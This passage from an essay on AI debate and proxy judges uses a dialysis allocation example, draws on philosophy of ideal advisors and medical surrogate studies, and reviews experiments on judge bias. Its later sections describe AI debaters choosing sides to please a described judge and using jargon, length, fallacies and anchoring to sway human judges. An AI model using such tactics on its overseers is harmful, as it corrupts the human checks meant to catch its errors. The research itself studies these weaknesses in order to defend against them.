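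None of this proves that an ideal advisor is impossible. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Gwern's outline includes two replies from later dissertations. Gerald Beaulieu argued that a good enough memory would let an advisor appreciate very different viewpoints. Anton Tupa argued that an advisor could assess a life from facts about it, without taking up its viewpoint, because knowing what something is like is not the same as evaluating it. Yudkowsky made a related point in his comment when he said that if he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was an absolutely great idea, but that this gives nobody a reason to feed him heroin now. An advisor may need to know how strongly a life would appeal to the person living it without feeling that appeal.

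If Tupa is right, the contractor didn't need to have been ill to judge well. How a life feels is also different from what it is worth to the person living it. If several strangers could relive a patient's week exactly as the patient lived it, they would probably agree about how pleasant or miserable it was. They could still disagree about whether another year of such weeks was worth having, since the patient might accept a miserable year to see a daughter graduate.

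Gwern also observes that Sobel's argument depends on an advisor who never makes a mistake. A hospital network can use a much less reliable advisor, because it only has to compare a few kinds of life roughly, not rank every life a patient might lead. But one of Sobel's points still applies to rough comparisons. Sobel writes that the limits removed by idealization “play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value” (quoted in Murphy 1999). A patient with four good afternoons a week may value one of them in a way that nobody with unlimited afternoons would. An advisor or healthy judge who corrects for the patient's limited outlook may therefore leave out some of what the patient values.

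### Would the answer matter to the patient?

Rosati's other objection is about authority. She holds that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. If a woman learns that she would want something under the specified conditions, that should matter to her at least somewhat, even if the thing itself still doesn't appeal to her.

Norlin illustrates the objection with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand her options fully, her advisor has to feel the friends' discomfort, and so may want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of her would want. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of him would love it.

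According to Shemmer, Rosati is unsure how much this objection shows. She doesn't require the ideal self to be the same person in the ordinary sense. The advice can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person want a better-informed view. A patient may want to know how dialysis would affect her work, or whether she could still look after a grandchild. An answer based on the contractor's general views about expected years of life might cover neither.

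Other philosophers reject the demand. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments from Rosati that something can benefit people only if they are capable of caring about it, and concludes that none succeeds. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's narrower complaint that full-information theories identify people with their present motives and so ignore their ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that those ideals are among their motives. For example, a bitter patient who wishes he were more forgiving already has a motive that an advisor could appeal to.

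Even if Sarch is right that something can be good for people who could never care about it, the network would need unusually good evidence before acting on a stranger's recommendation to impose it. Rosati's demand also covers only part of the dialysis question, because it concerns what is good for each patient, and a patient can accept that an allocation is fair even though it is bad for her. But fairness depends partly on how much each person stands to lose, so the contractor could fail Rosati's test for many patients with a single number.

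Shemmer raises a difficulty that applies even to a person's own advisor. Suppose John wants his neighbor to clean their common path more often. His wish reflects his own goals, not what is good for the neighbor. The same is true of the wishes of a proxy judge, or of any advisor whose goals differ from the actual person's. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. This circularity is a problem for a philosopher who wants a definition, but a network that only needs a decent judge can still require benevolence.

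Shemmer offers a weaker requirement, that advice be open to justification. Someone whom the person reasonably trusts should be able to see why the advice makes sense, even if the person can't follow the justification. He imagines an advisor who converts to a religion when the information permits but doesn't require it. The advisor may now want the person to convert as well, but the person can reasonably decline. The contractor's priority for expected years looks much like this conversion, since one fully informed person may hold it while another may not. Someone whom the patients trust would therefore want to hear a reason for the priority that doesn't depend on already sharing it.

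### Predicting an advisor instead of replacing one

The contractor's job could be to predict what each patient's ideal advisor would say. The contractor does not have to become that advisor or agree with them, just as a travel agent who dislikes the sea may be very good at booking beach vacations.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* supports this way out by distinguishing between defining what is good for someone and estimating it. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, so one impossible comparison can ruin it, but an estimate can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Yudkowsky draws an analogy to chess. No real computer can search every line of play to the end, as a perfect player would, but knowing what the perfect player would be looking for is enough to start writing a program that plays well.

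Someone who predicts an advisor's judgment doesn't have to live through the lives being compared, which answers much of what Sobel said about order and forgetting. But if Rosati is right that no advisor could compare a sympathetic life with an obtuse one, then the advisor has no preference between them to predict, and a debate about that preference has no correct answer.

A less demanding ideal would be safer, because, as Norlin notes, Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require knowledge of everything about one's options. Rosati might accept a theory that asked what a person would want if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing. Rosati also writes of ordinary optimal conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. A proxy could more easily predict what someone would want under this kind of ideal. A clinic can find out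 what patients say after a calm week and a long talk with someone who has been on dialysis for years, while nobody knows what a patient with unlimited experience would say.

### Two questions to put to a judge

A developer can ask the judge “What is right?” or “What would these people endorse on reflection?” Even a perfect judge can give different answers to the two questions. The contractor, after full reflection, answers 60 to the first. A contractor who knew everything relevant about the patients, their families and the clinic staff, and about the network's rule for combining their views, would answer 35 to the second, without having to agree with that answer.

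Suppose the contractor, after a debate on the second question, says 50. The bookkeeping from the first section then looks like this.

| Question | Debate verdict | Judge's idealized verdict | Target verdict | Idealization error | Representation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is right? | 70 | 60 | 35 | +10 | +25 |
| What would these people endorse on reflection? | 50 | 35 | 35 | +15 | 0 |

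The second question removes the representation error because the judge has to find the target itself. The judge can still be mistaken about other people, but better debate could correct that. This mistake will not always be smaller than the representation error. A contractor with strange ideas about kidney patients might have answered 90, which would be further from the target than the answer to the first question.

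Much of the dispute now concerns facts. Suppose the debater who defends 35 cites a survey in which most people on the waiting list put equal chances first. The opponent replies that the researchers never told them how many years of life would be lost this way. The first debater then cites a smaller study in which patients saw those figures, discussed them for an afternoon and mostly kept their view. The contractor may have no special insight into fairness but can still ask who answered the survey, how the researchers worded it and whether the sickest patients were too tired to take part. Each debater has a reason to look for flaws in the other's evidence, as in any other factual debate.

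Testimony can add what a survey leaves out. A patient who describes the hours after a session, or what it is like to plan a life around three mornings a week, gives the contractor some of the inside knowledge that Sobel and Rosati worried about. But the debater chooses which patient the contractor hears from, and will choose one who helps the debater's case.

Debaters can also easily exploit stereotypes. One might assert that old people have had their lives and would gladly make way for the young. A contractor who already half believes this may accept it without evidence. The opponent can challenge the claim, but only by using statements that could have made other points. The opponent may do better to leave the contractor's prejudice alone and offer a rival stereotype.

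The words "on reflection" make this worse, because a debater can dismiss any inconvenient testimony as something the speaker would give up after clearer thought. For example, a debater could say that patients who want equal chances are merely frightened, while those who favor expected years have thought it through. Nobody can observe the patients' idealized values to check. The network could require a debater who makes such a claim to name the fact the patients lack or the mistake they have made. It could then test a sample of these claims by giving fifty patients the missing fact and asking them again.

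Some value judgments remain after the question changes. Somebody still has to decide what counts as reflection and how to combine the patients' answers. We saw with the contractor's own ideal selves that different ways of reflecting can lead to different numbers.

The patients might also endorse something indefensible. If most of them would, even after reflection, put recent immigrants at the bottom of the list, a judge asked only what the patients would endorse has to report that. Asking the judge what is right at least allows an objection. The network could ask both questions and record the answers separately. It would then know that the contractor thinks 70 is right but expects the patients to endorse 50, a disagreement that a single number would hide.

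### How well relatives predict patients' choices

Medicine has long dealt with a version of the second question. When patients can no longer decide for themselves, a surrogate, often a close relative, usually decides for them. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate decides as the patient would, rather than as the surrogate would choose. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into the question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if able to, and the moral claim that acting on that decision is right. A network that asks a judge what its patients would endorse has already accepted a moral claim of this kind, so the judge only has to make the prediction.

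The usual alternative is to decide by the patient's *best interests*, which means choosing whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being (*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, 2025). The patient's preferences still matter, but the surrogate has more room to overrule them.

Researchers can test surrogates' predictions by asking patients who can still answer what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and separately asking the surrogates to guess those answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates guessed correctly 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

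*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) says that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. Their 68 percent accuracy is better than a coin toss, but a stranger could sometimes match it by making the same guess for every patient. If seven in ten patients would refuse a certain treatment, always guessing "refuse" would be right 70 percent of the time.

The direction of the mistakes matters more for a proxy judge. In *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (2001), Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues asked surrogates to predict a close relative's or friend's wishes and also to say what they would want for themselves. The surrogates' predictions resembled their own wishes more than the other person's. Most errors came from surrogates wrongly assuming that the other person wanted what they wanted. Projection was still reasonable, because people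 who are close often want the same things, and surrogates who assumed similarity were right more often than those who assumed a difference.

A hired stranger has less reason to expect that similarity but may project anyway. Projection could explain how the contractor arrives at 50, between the contractor's own answer of 70 and the patients' 35. This is worse than random misjudgment because it pushes every estimate toward the same person's opinion. Random overestimates and underestimates of patients' concern for equal chances would partly cancel in a rule for the whole clinic. Projection counts as idealization error in the table, but it brings back much of the problem that the second question was supposed to remove.

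The relatives in these studies had no debaters and usually no survey data on what similar patients wanted. A good debate might have exposed some of their projection. But most had known the patient for years, while a proxy judge may have an hour with a transcript.

### Could an algorithm predict better?

If relatives often know little more than a good statistic would provide, a statistic might replace some of their guesswork. Shalowitz and his coauthors discussed this idea in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), and Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes their design. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their background, health, values and experiences, and the treatment they would want in various situations.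 A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably want. Rid and Wendler argued that, for an average person, the predictor would be at least as accurate as a surrogate.

Critics worry that such a model would treat a patient as a member of a demographic group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a language model tuned to the individual, which would learn from material the patient had produced, such as messages and posts, and predict what treatment the patient would choose. The proposal is most appealing when no option is medically best. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a defense of the proposal, notes that the decision then depends on how the patient would weigh risks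 and benefits, and that surrogates often find making this prediction alone very stressful.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, sets out a dilemma for personalized predictors. If the patient's digital records contain real evidence about treatment preferences, people can read it directly, along with context that a model would partly lose. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but that answer will at best reflect what similar people want.

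Debaters face the same dilemma when they describe the stakeholders. If a debater quotes interviews with patients on the waiting list, the contractor can read them. If there were no interviews, an account of what the patients would want is a guess about people of their age and background, however personal it sounds. Marchegiani's argument is weaker when there is too much evidence to read. A clinic with ten thousand pages of interviews could reasonably use a model to find the relevant passages, as long as the contractor could check them.

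There is little evidence that predictors beat relatives in practice. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) reviewed the field and found that preference prediction was routine in advertising but had not yet extended to patients' medical decisions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that AI may be more reliable than surrogates, but that research has not yet settled how the two compare. A fair test would ask predictors and relatives the same questions about the same patients, and compare both with a baseline that always guesses the most common answer.

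All these measures compare a prediction with what patients say they want, not with what they would want after reflection. Suppose a woman tells researchers that she would refuse dialysis because she believes she would never leave the hospital again. Her son knows this is false and predicts that she would accept, because he expects her to change her mind once she learns the facts. The researchers would count his prediction as wrong, and count a daughter who shares her mother's mistake as right, even though the son's prediction may reflect the woman's idealized values better than her own answer does.

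The 68 percent figure measures how well relatives predict each other's present wishes, not their idealized values. Their accuracy about idealized values could be higher or lower, and nobody can calculate it without access to those values. But a proxy who can't predict what people want now will usually struggle to predict their idealized values, since present wishes are the natural place to start.

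Those wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. Some may have learned what their illness was like, which would make their later preference closer to an idealized one. Others may have been exhausted or depressed. A predictor trained on old answers can't distinguish these cases, and a judge needs to ask which has happened before treating either answer as the patient's considered view.

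A simpler remedy for most people on the dialysis list is to ask them. Substituted judgment is meant for patients who can't answer, though some stakeholders in other decisions could never answer. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) says that an inferred preference must not replace a patient's current account when the patient can take part. A developer who needs thousands of verdicts can't consult the whole list about each debate, but could interview a good sample beforehand and require the judge to read their answers.

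### Judges with a duty to the people affected

To answer the second question, the contractor has to report 35 while believing 60 is right. Better information won't ensure this, because a judge who knows what the patients would endorse might still vote for 60, out of conviction or because the network would prefer it.

The law has long dealt with a similar problem. A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else, known as the principal. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons for these duties. First, clients and patients hand power to people who know more than they do, which leaves them vulnerable. Second, no contract can specify what the expert should do in every situation, so the duties fill the gaps with roughly what both sides would have agreed to if they could have negotiated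 everything. A judge's instructions have the same gaps, because nobody can foresee every argument a debater will invent.

For the contractor, loyalty would mean answering on the patients' behalf and having no stake in pleasing the network. Care would mean checking a survey before relying on it and saying so when the evidence doesn't support any number. Benthall and Shekman cite the *prudent investor rule*, which binds trustees to a standard drawn from financial theory so that they don't have to guess at each beneficiary's taste in shares. A clinic could likewise set rules of evidence so that its judges would not each have to decide how far to trust a moving story.

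When beneficiaries' interests conflict, some fiduciaries also have a duty of impartiality. They must not let self-interest or favoritism influence how they balance those interests, but they need not treat everyone equally. The contractor could choose either 35 or 60 and still satisfy this duty, so the network would still need a rule for combining what different patients want.

It would also have to say who the principals are. Benthall and Shekman put this step, along with deciding what the system is for, before any technical design. The answer isn't obvious, because the network pays the contractor and an AI company may be running the debates. If the network saves money when the number is high, a judge who hopes to be rehired has a conflict of interest. An AI judge has no career to protect, but Benthall and Shekman assign the fiduciary duty to whoever operates the system, so the network would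 still have that duty if it replaced the contractor with a model.

Loyalty and care do not make anyone accurate. Most of the relatives in the surrogate studies were presumably loyal to the patients, and about a third of their answers were wrong. Fiduciary law adds a way to review decisions afterward. Trustees keep records and give an account to the beneficiaries, and a court can review what they did. If the contractor had to write down the evidence behind each verdict, a representative the patients trust could judge whether the reasons are sound, which is close to what Shemmer asks of good advice. Once a developer has trained a model on thousands of verdicts, it is hard to undo the effect of a bad one, so the representative would need to see a sample of the contractor's reasons before training begins.

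## How a judge's prior beliefs change the result of a debate

The contractor had opinions about illness, old age and fairness before reading the dialysis debate, as would any patient or nurse judging it instead. Some of these opinions rest on mistakes that a good debate should correct. Researchers can check whether it does when the question is factual.

### Mainstream and skeptical judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The 121 claims were much narrower than these beliefs. A judge could be right about masks in general and still be wrong about the claim that homemade cloth masks block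 viral particles less well than surgical masks. Another claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure.

Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then argued for opposite answers over three rounds while the judge questioned them, and the judge answered again at the end. In other sessions, the judge heard from a single GPT-4o advisor. The researchers randomly chose which answer the advisor argued for, so it was wrong about half the time. They collected 448 sessions of each kind.

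| Judges | Format | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Mainstream | Single advisor | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Skeptical | Single advisor | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |

The last two columns are shares of all sessions, and some of them follow by arithmetic from the published accuracy and switching rates.

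Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that mainstream judges benefited more, since they were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with the single advisor, against 4.7 points for the skeptics. Neither the skeptics' advantage nor the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Most of that difference comes from how badly the mainstream judges did with the advisor. They corrected their own mistakes equally often in both formats, but the advisor talked them out of right answers far more often than the debaters did. When judges started with the right answer and the advisor argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for skeptics. Perhaps people who distrust health authorities are also slower to trust an AI advisor, though the researchers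 did not test this.

The comparison between formats has another weakness. All 68 judges did the advisor sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful than the original group and had already practiced. The seven-point gain is safer evidence because it was measured in the same people before and after a debate. Carro and colleagues also found a gain among human judges, and they ruled out practice as an explanation by giving each person only one debate.

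Even so, the two groups' similar accuracy doesn't mean they agreed. If a mainstream judge and a skeptic had ruled on the same hundred claims with these accuracy rates, they could have given the same verdict on as few as 40 or as many as 98, depending on how many mistakes they shared. A developer who looked only at accuracy would regard the two judges as interchangeable even if they often disagreed.

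Rahman and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to imitate each human judge, based on the person's age, politics, education and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates in which the debaters knew whom they were addressing, the imitations were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the humans. However, they gave the same verdict as the person they were imitating only about two-thirds of the time, no more often than GPT-4o did without any description. This hardly matters for checking claims about masks, as long as the imitation is accurate, but a model playing a 70-year-old patient on the dialysis question would be useful only if it answered as that patient would.

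Judges also have beliefs about AI itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI system was usually but not always right, and had them assess its answers to hard questions. Some participants read the system's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it further. This made them more accurate when the system was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In a second study, participants researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. More time and information can therefore strengthen a mistaken belief if people start by assuming the answer is probably correct.

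### Debaters who know their judge

A debater who knows what the judge believes can take advantage of that. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested this on subjective questions, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers first asked four AI models for their own views on 300 questions, repeating and rewording each question, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers.

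The researchers then described a judge whose character they had written to clash with a model's own view, told the model it would debate before that judge, and let it choose a side. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might face a judge described as vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side such a judge would likely favor. Without a description of the judge, they rarely switched.

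Only the debaters saw these descriptions. The judge, a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned character and was told to be objective. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debaters will choose a side to please a judge, but it didn't test whether this persuades a judge who holds the described views.

Choosing positions to suit the judge could do harm even if it doesn't win the judge over. Suppose both dialysis debaters know that the judge is a healthy thirty-year-old who cares about lost years of life. If each can choose its own number, both may choose high ones and argue over whether 65 or 75 is better, and the judge will never hear a serious case for equal chances. The researchers avoided this by giving the second debater whichever side the first had rejected. A network could do the same, but someone would have to decide which positions should be debated.

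The models won more often when they argued for their stated beliefs. The researchers take this as support for the hypothesis behind debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. GPT-5-chat's comparisons of individual arguments fit this hypothesis less well. Without being told what the writers believed, it rated arguments against the writer's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

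A simpler explanation for the wins is that the judge may have already agreed with the debaters. Models trained on similar text may hold similar moral views, in which case a debater defending its own view would usually be defending the judge's view too. The researchers didn't measure the judge's views beforehand, but they found that it picked the same side of a question in about 85 percent of repeated debates, even as the debaters changed. They suspect that its prior beliefs were a large part of the reason. But some of the questions were lopsided. For example, one was about whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and almost any debate judge would answer that consistently.

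Speaking order also affected the result. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker, who had seen the other side's latest argument and had the last word, won more often than chance in nearly every pairing of models. The researchers ran a second version in which both debaters wrote at the same time, and showed the judge each exchange in both orders so that any preference for one position would cancel out.

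### Tricks of presentation

People bring habits of judgment to a debate as well as beliefs. They may mistake a long answer for a thorough one, or technical language for expertise. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether debaters could exploit such habits. They published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to search the data for a favorable result.

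The researchers built 68 debates from four detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote the later speeches of one side, sometimes the truthful one and sometimes the other, to use one of four tricks: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies such as presenting only two options when there are more, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. After exclusions, 369 people remained, each of whom had judged one debate.

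Call the debaters A and B, and let $X$ be 1 if A used a trick, −1 if B did, and 0 if neither did. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance that a judge sided with A as

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta X),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, $\alpha$ reflects how often A wins without tricks, and $\beta$ measures the tricks' effect. The average shift toward whichever side used the trick is then

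$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\alpha + \beta) - \sigma(\alpha - \beta)\right].$$

This came to 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the trick from one debater to the other would therefore change each side's chance of winning by about 17 points.

The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant. Each trick was tested on only about 80 judges, too few to reliably detect effects of that size. The longer speeches also contained another supporting reason, so judges may have favored them partly for their substance.

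A typical trick would probably have a smaller effect than 8.6 points. Before showing the rewritten debates to people, the researchers tried them on six AI models and kept only those that moved at least one model toward the side using the trick and moved none away from it. They also departed from their published plan, for example by excluding people who read faster than 400 words a minute. They told the debaters to use the tricks, so the experiment doesn't show whether debaters would learn them in training. The long critiques in Google DeepMind's early runs suggest that extra length, at least, is easy to learn.

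Liu and colleagues found an order effect with human judges too, but in the opposite direction from the one with the AI judge. People identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the same side always spoke first within each story, so the truthful side opened in two stories and spoke second in two others. The culprit may have been easier to spot in one pair, so these results don't establish that people favor the first speaker and models the last.

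After giving their verdicts, 88 people correctly identified which side had used a trick. They had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Noticing a trick may help people resist it, or people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Although these stories had known culprits, the same method would work on an ethical question because it doesn't require a known correct answer. Suppose a debater argues for giving more weight to expected years, and the contractor moves to 60 when the case is in plain language but to 70 when the same facts and reasons are in medical jargon. The contractor would presumably not endorse being swayed by jargon, so the network could learn that at least one of those verdicts contains an idealization error without knowing what the contractor would ideally conclude. The method can't show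 that a judge is free of error, though, since a contractor who resists every trick may still be badly wrong about what dialysis is like.

### Judges with years of practice

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 22,361 cases to study 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. These magistrates hear the same kind of case every day, deciding whether people charged with crimes must pay bail to go home before trial. The hearings resemble an AI debate in that the magistrate listens to a prosecutor and a public defender before deciding.

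The researchers fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to each magistrate's record. The questions covered matters such as the defendant's age, earlier warrants and current charge. About 18 percent of the cases didn't fit any good tree for their magistrate, and the researchers set these aside. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small tree matched at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions. Most magistrates were fairly predictable, though leaving out the cases that didn't fit made them look more predictable than they were.

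But a decision tree that fit one magistrate's rulings usually did poorly on the others'. One magistrate's tree had an error rate of about 6 percent on that magistrate's own cases, but a much higher rate on the cases of two colleagues. The trees for another pair of magistrates gave opposite answers in 94 percent of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. Manchanda and colleagues also matched similar cases and found that two such cases had the same outcome about 76 percent of the time before the same magistrate, but only about 55 percent of the time before different magistrates.

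Overall, the magistrates refused release without payment in 82.5 percent of cases. Two magistrates who each refused at that rate without reading the file would still agree about 71 percent of the time. The 55 percent figure must therefore depend on how the researchers drew their sample, or on some magistrates refusing far more often than others. The gap between 76 and 55 percent is more informative than either number alone. The cases were similar rather than identical, and court records leave out details such as how violent an assault was. Both problems would make a single magistrate look inconsistent too, so they don't easily explain why different magistrates agreed less.

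So these magistrates did not come to share a way of deciding, even with practice and after hearing from both sides. It's harder to say whether any of them was wrong, because a bail decision combines a forecast of whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble with a judgment about how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail. A magistrate who releases more young defendants may think they are less dangerous than colleagues believe, or that jail does them more harm. Manchanda and colleagues had no data on what defendants did after release. Such data might have tested the forecasts, but even perfect data wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

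### Mistake or difference in values?

The same ambiguity affects any ethical debate whose result depends on the judge. Write $v$ for a judge's verdict, $v^*$ for the same judge's idealized verdict, and $e = v - v^*$ for the idealization error. The difference between two judges is then

$$v_1 - v_2 = (v_1^* - v_2^*) + (e_1 - e_2).$$

On a factual question, both judges would reach the same answer under ideal conditions, so the first bracket is zero and their disagreement comes entirely from error. If a skeptic and a mainstream judge disagree about cloth masks, at least one of them is mistaken. On a question of value, their ideal answers may also differ, so both brackets can be nonzero.

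Suppose the contractor says 70 after the dialysis debate and a patient says 30. Under ideal conditions, they might settle on 60 and 35, in which case 25 points of the disagreement come from their values and 15 from their mistakes. Or they might both settle on 50, in which case all 40 points come from mistakes. We can't tell which is true from the two verdicts alone.

Scoring the judges for accuracy doesn't help, because somebody has to write the answer key. If the network put 60 in the key, the contractor would score fairly well and the patient poorly, and if it put 35, the reverse would happen. Either way, the score would count a difference in values as a mistake, and a developer who used it to train or select judges would be favoring the values of whoever wrote the key.

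A better test would present one debate to several groups of stakeholders and measure how their disagreement changes as they learn more. The network could recruit patients, relatives, clinic staff and some outsiders like the contractor. Everyone would give a number before and after the debate. They would then all receive the same checked information, such as how unreliable survival estimates are and what patients say about life on dialysis. They would have a week to think and ask questions before giving a third number.

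Suppose that patients average 30 after the debate and contractors average 70. The extra week could lead to several results.

| Patients after a week | Contractors after a week | Gap | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 52 | 4 | Mistakes explained most of the disagreement |
| 35 | 60 | 25 | Mistakes explained some of it, and values may explain the rest |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | Both groups had made the same mistake, and they still disagree |
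| 20 | 80 | 60 | They understand their disagreement better, or have dug in |

In the third row, both verdicts fall by ten points, so the gap between them stays the same. Only a narrowing gap suggests that the groups had disagreed by mistake.

Even that is weaker evidence than it looks, because a skilled debater could pull everyone toward the same wrong answer. The tricks in the detective debates would narrow the gap between patients and contractors if patients were more easily swayed. The network should therefore prepare several versions of the debate, varying which side speaks first and which has the more polished language, and assign them at random within each group. Patients and contractors have probably learned something if they end up near 50 whichever version they read, but not if they follow whichever side has the better writing. The groups should also deliberate separately at first,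 so that patients don't defer to doctors just because they sound confident.

If the gap remains, its cause is also unclear. Recchia and colleagues' participants had time to do research and became more confident in wrong answers, so a week of reading might leave both groups' mistakes in place. To check for this, the network could ask factual questions, such as how many years of life the clinic would lose by giving every patient an equal chance. If patients and contractors start with very different estimates, finish with the same one, and still choose 35 and 60, a factual mistake on that point no longer explains the gap. If their estimates remain far apart, it's too early to attribute the gap to their values.

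Some of the change in answers will be noise. The magistrates were often inconsistent across similar cases, and a patient asked twice in a week may give two different numbers for no particular reason. A comparison group in each category should therefore answer at the same times without receiving the new information. The test would also need many more judges than a single debate usually has.

None of the experiments above did this. Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with opposing beliefs but asked them about facts, while *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used moral questions but only one AI judge. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because it tracked values as well as verdicts. It had AI models debate questions of moral blame and recorded which values each model mentioned. Two models' values overlapped more when the models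 agreed on a verdict, with overlap measured as the number of values both mentioned divided by the number either mentioned. Some models that changed their verdicts also began to mention values that only their opponent had mentioned in the first round.

One would expect this if the models had been persuaded that a neglected value mattered, but also if they had picked up their opponent's vocabulary along with its conclusion. The models also had no stake in the outcome. With human judges, the network could return to a patient who had moved from 30 to 48 and ask, a month and a dozen dialysis sessions later, whether 48 still seemed right.

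## Who is chosen to judge, and who is left out

The contractor got the job because the hospital network hired a labeling company that had the contractor on its roster. Nobody on the waiting list had a say. A *judge pool* is the set of people or models from which a developer draws judges, and it can differ from the stakeholders for reasons unrelated to the debate. Recruiters can reach only some people, some applicants fail a test, and some judges' views are lost after they judge.

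### From the people affected to the final judges

A developer could begin by listing the people a decision affects. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Liao, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes a method at Anthropic for training a model on public input that starts by identifying a target population. Many projects begin instead with whoever a recruitment platform can supply. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) analyzes 94 papers on alignment and describes the question of whose values AI should follow as under-examined.

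Recruitment platforms miss many people. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors, recruited participants in several languages through the crowdwork site Prolific. The researchers tried to balance the groups, but the site had so few Chinese participants that this was hard to do at scale. Many of the people they found were experienced at evaluating AI and might not behave like ordinary users.

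OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how the company's models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English, a requirement that OpenAI admits biased the sample. Most teams in an OpenAI grant program on public input struggled to reach people across the digital divide, and some found that people who signed up online tended to be optimistic about AI. A kidney patient in her seventies who doesn't own a computer will never see the advertisement for judges, even though she has a great deal at stake in the dialysis decision.

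Applicants then have to pass a filter. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six families of AI models for details such as who supplied the human feedback. OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for its InstructGPT model in 2022, choosing them partly by how closely their rankings and flagging of sensitive content matched those of its researchers. This is a reasonable way to find people who understand the instructions, but it also favors applicants who share the researchers' sense of what is offensive. In a similar project that year, Anthropic mainly hired American workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and kept the most prolific, without screening for agreement.

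Education is another common filter. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, used a vendor that generally looked for annotators with at least a bachelor's degree. Of the annotators, 80 percent came from India or Nigeria. All 61 people who evaluated answers to moral dilemmas for *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) also had degrees. Technical education makes sense for a test of computer skills, but it is much less obvious why moral judgment would require a degree.

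| Project | Age | Education | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | 75% under 35 | 90% had a degree | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% United States |
| Anthropic, 2022 | About 80% aged 45 or under | Over 70% had a degree | All in the United States |
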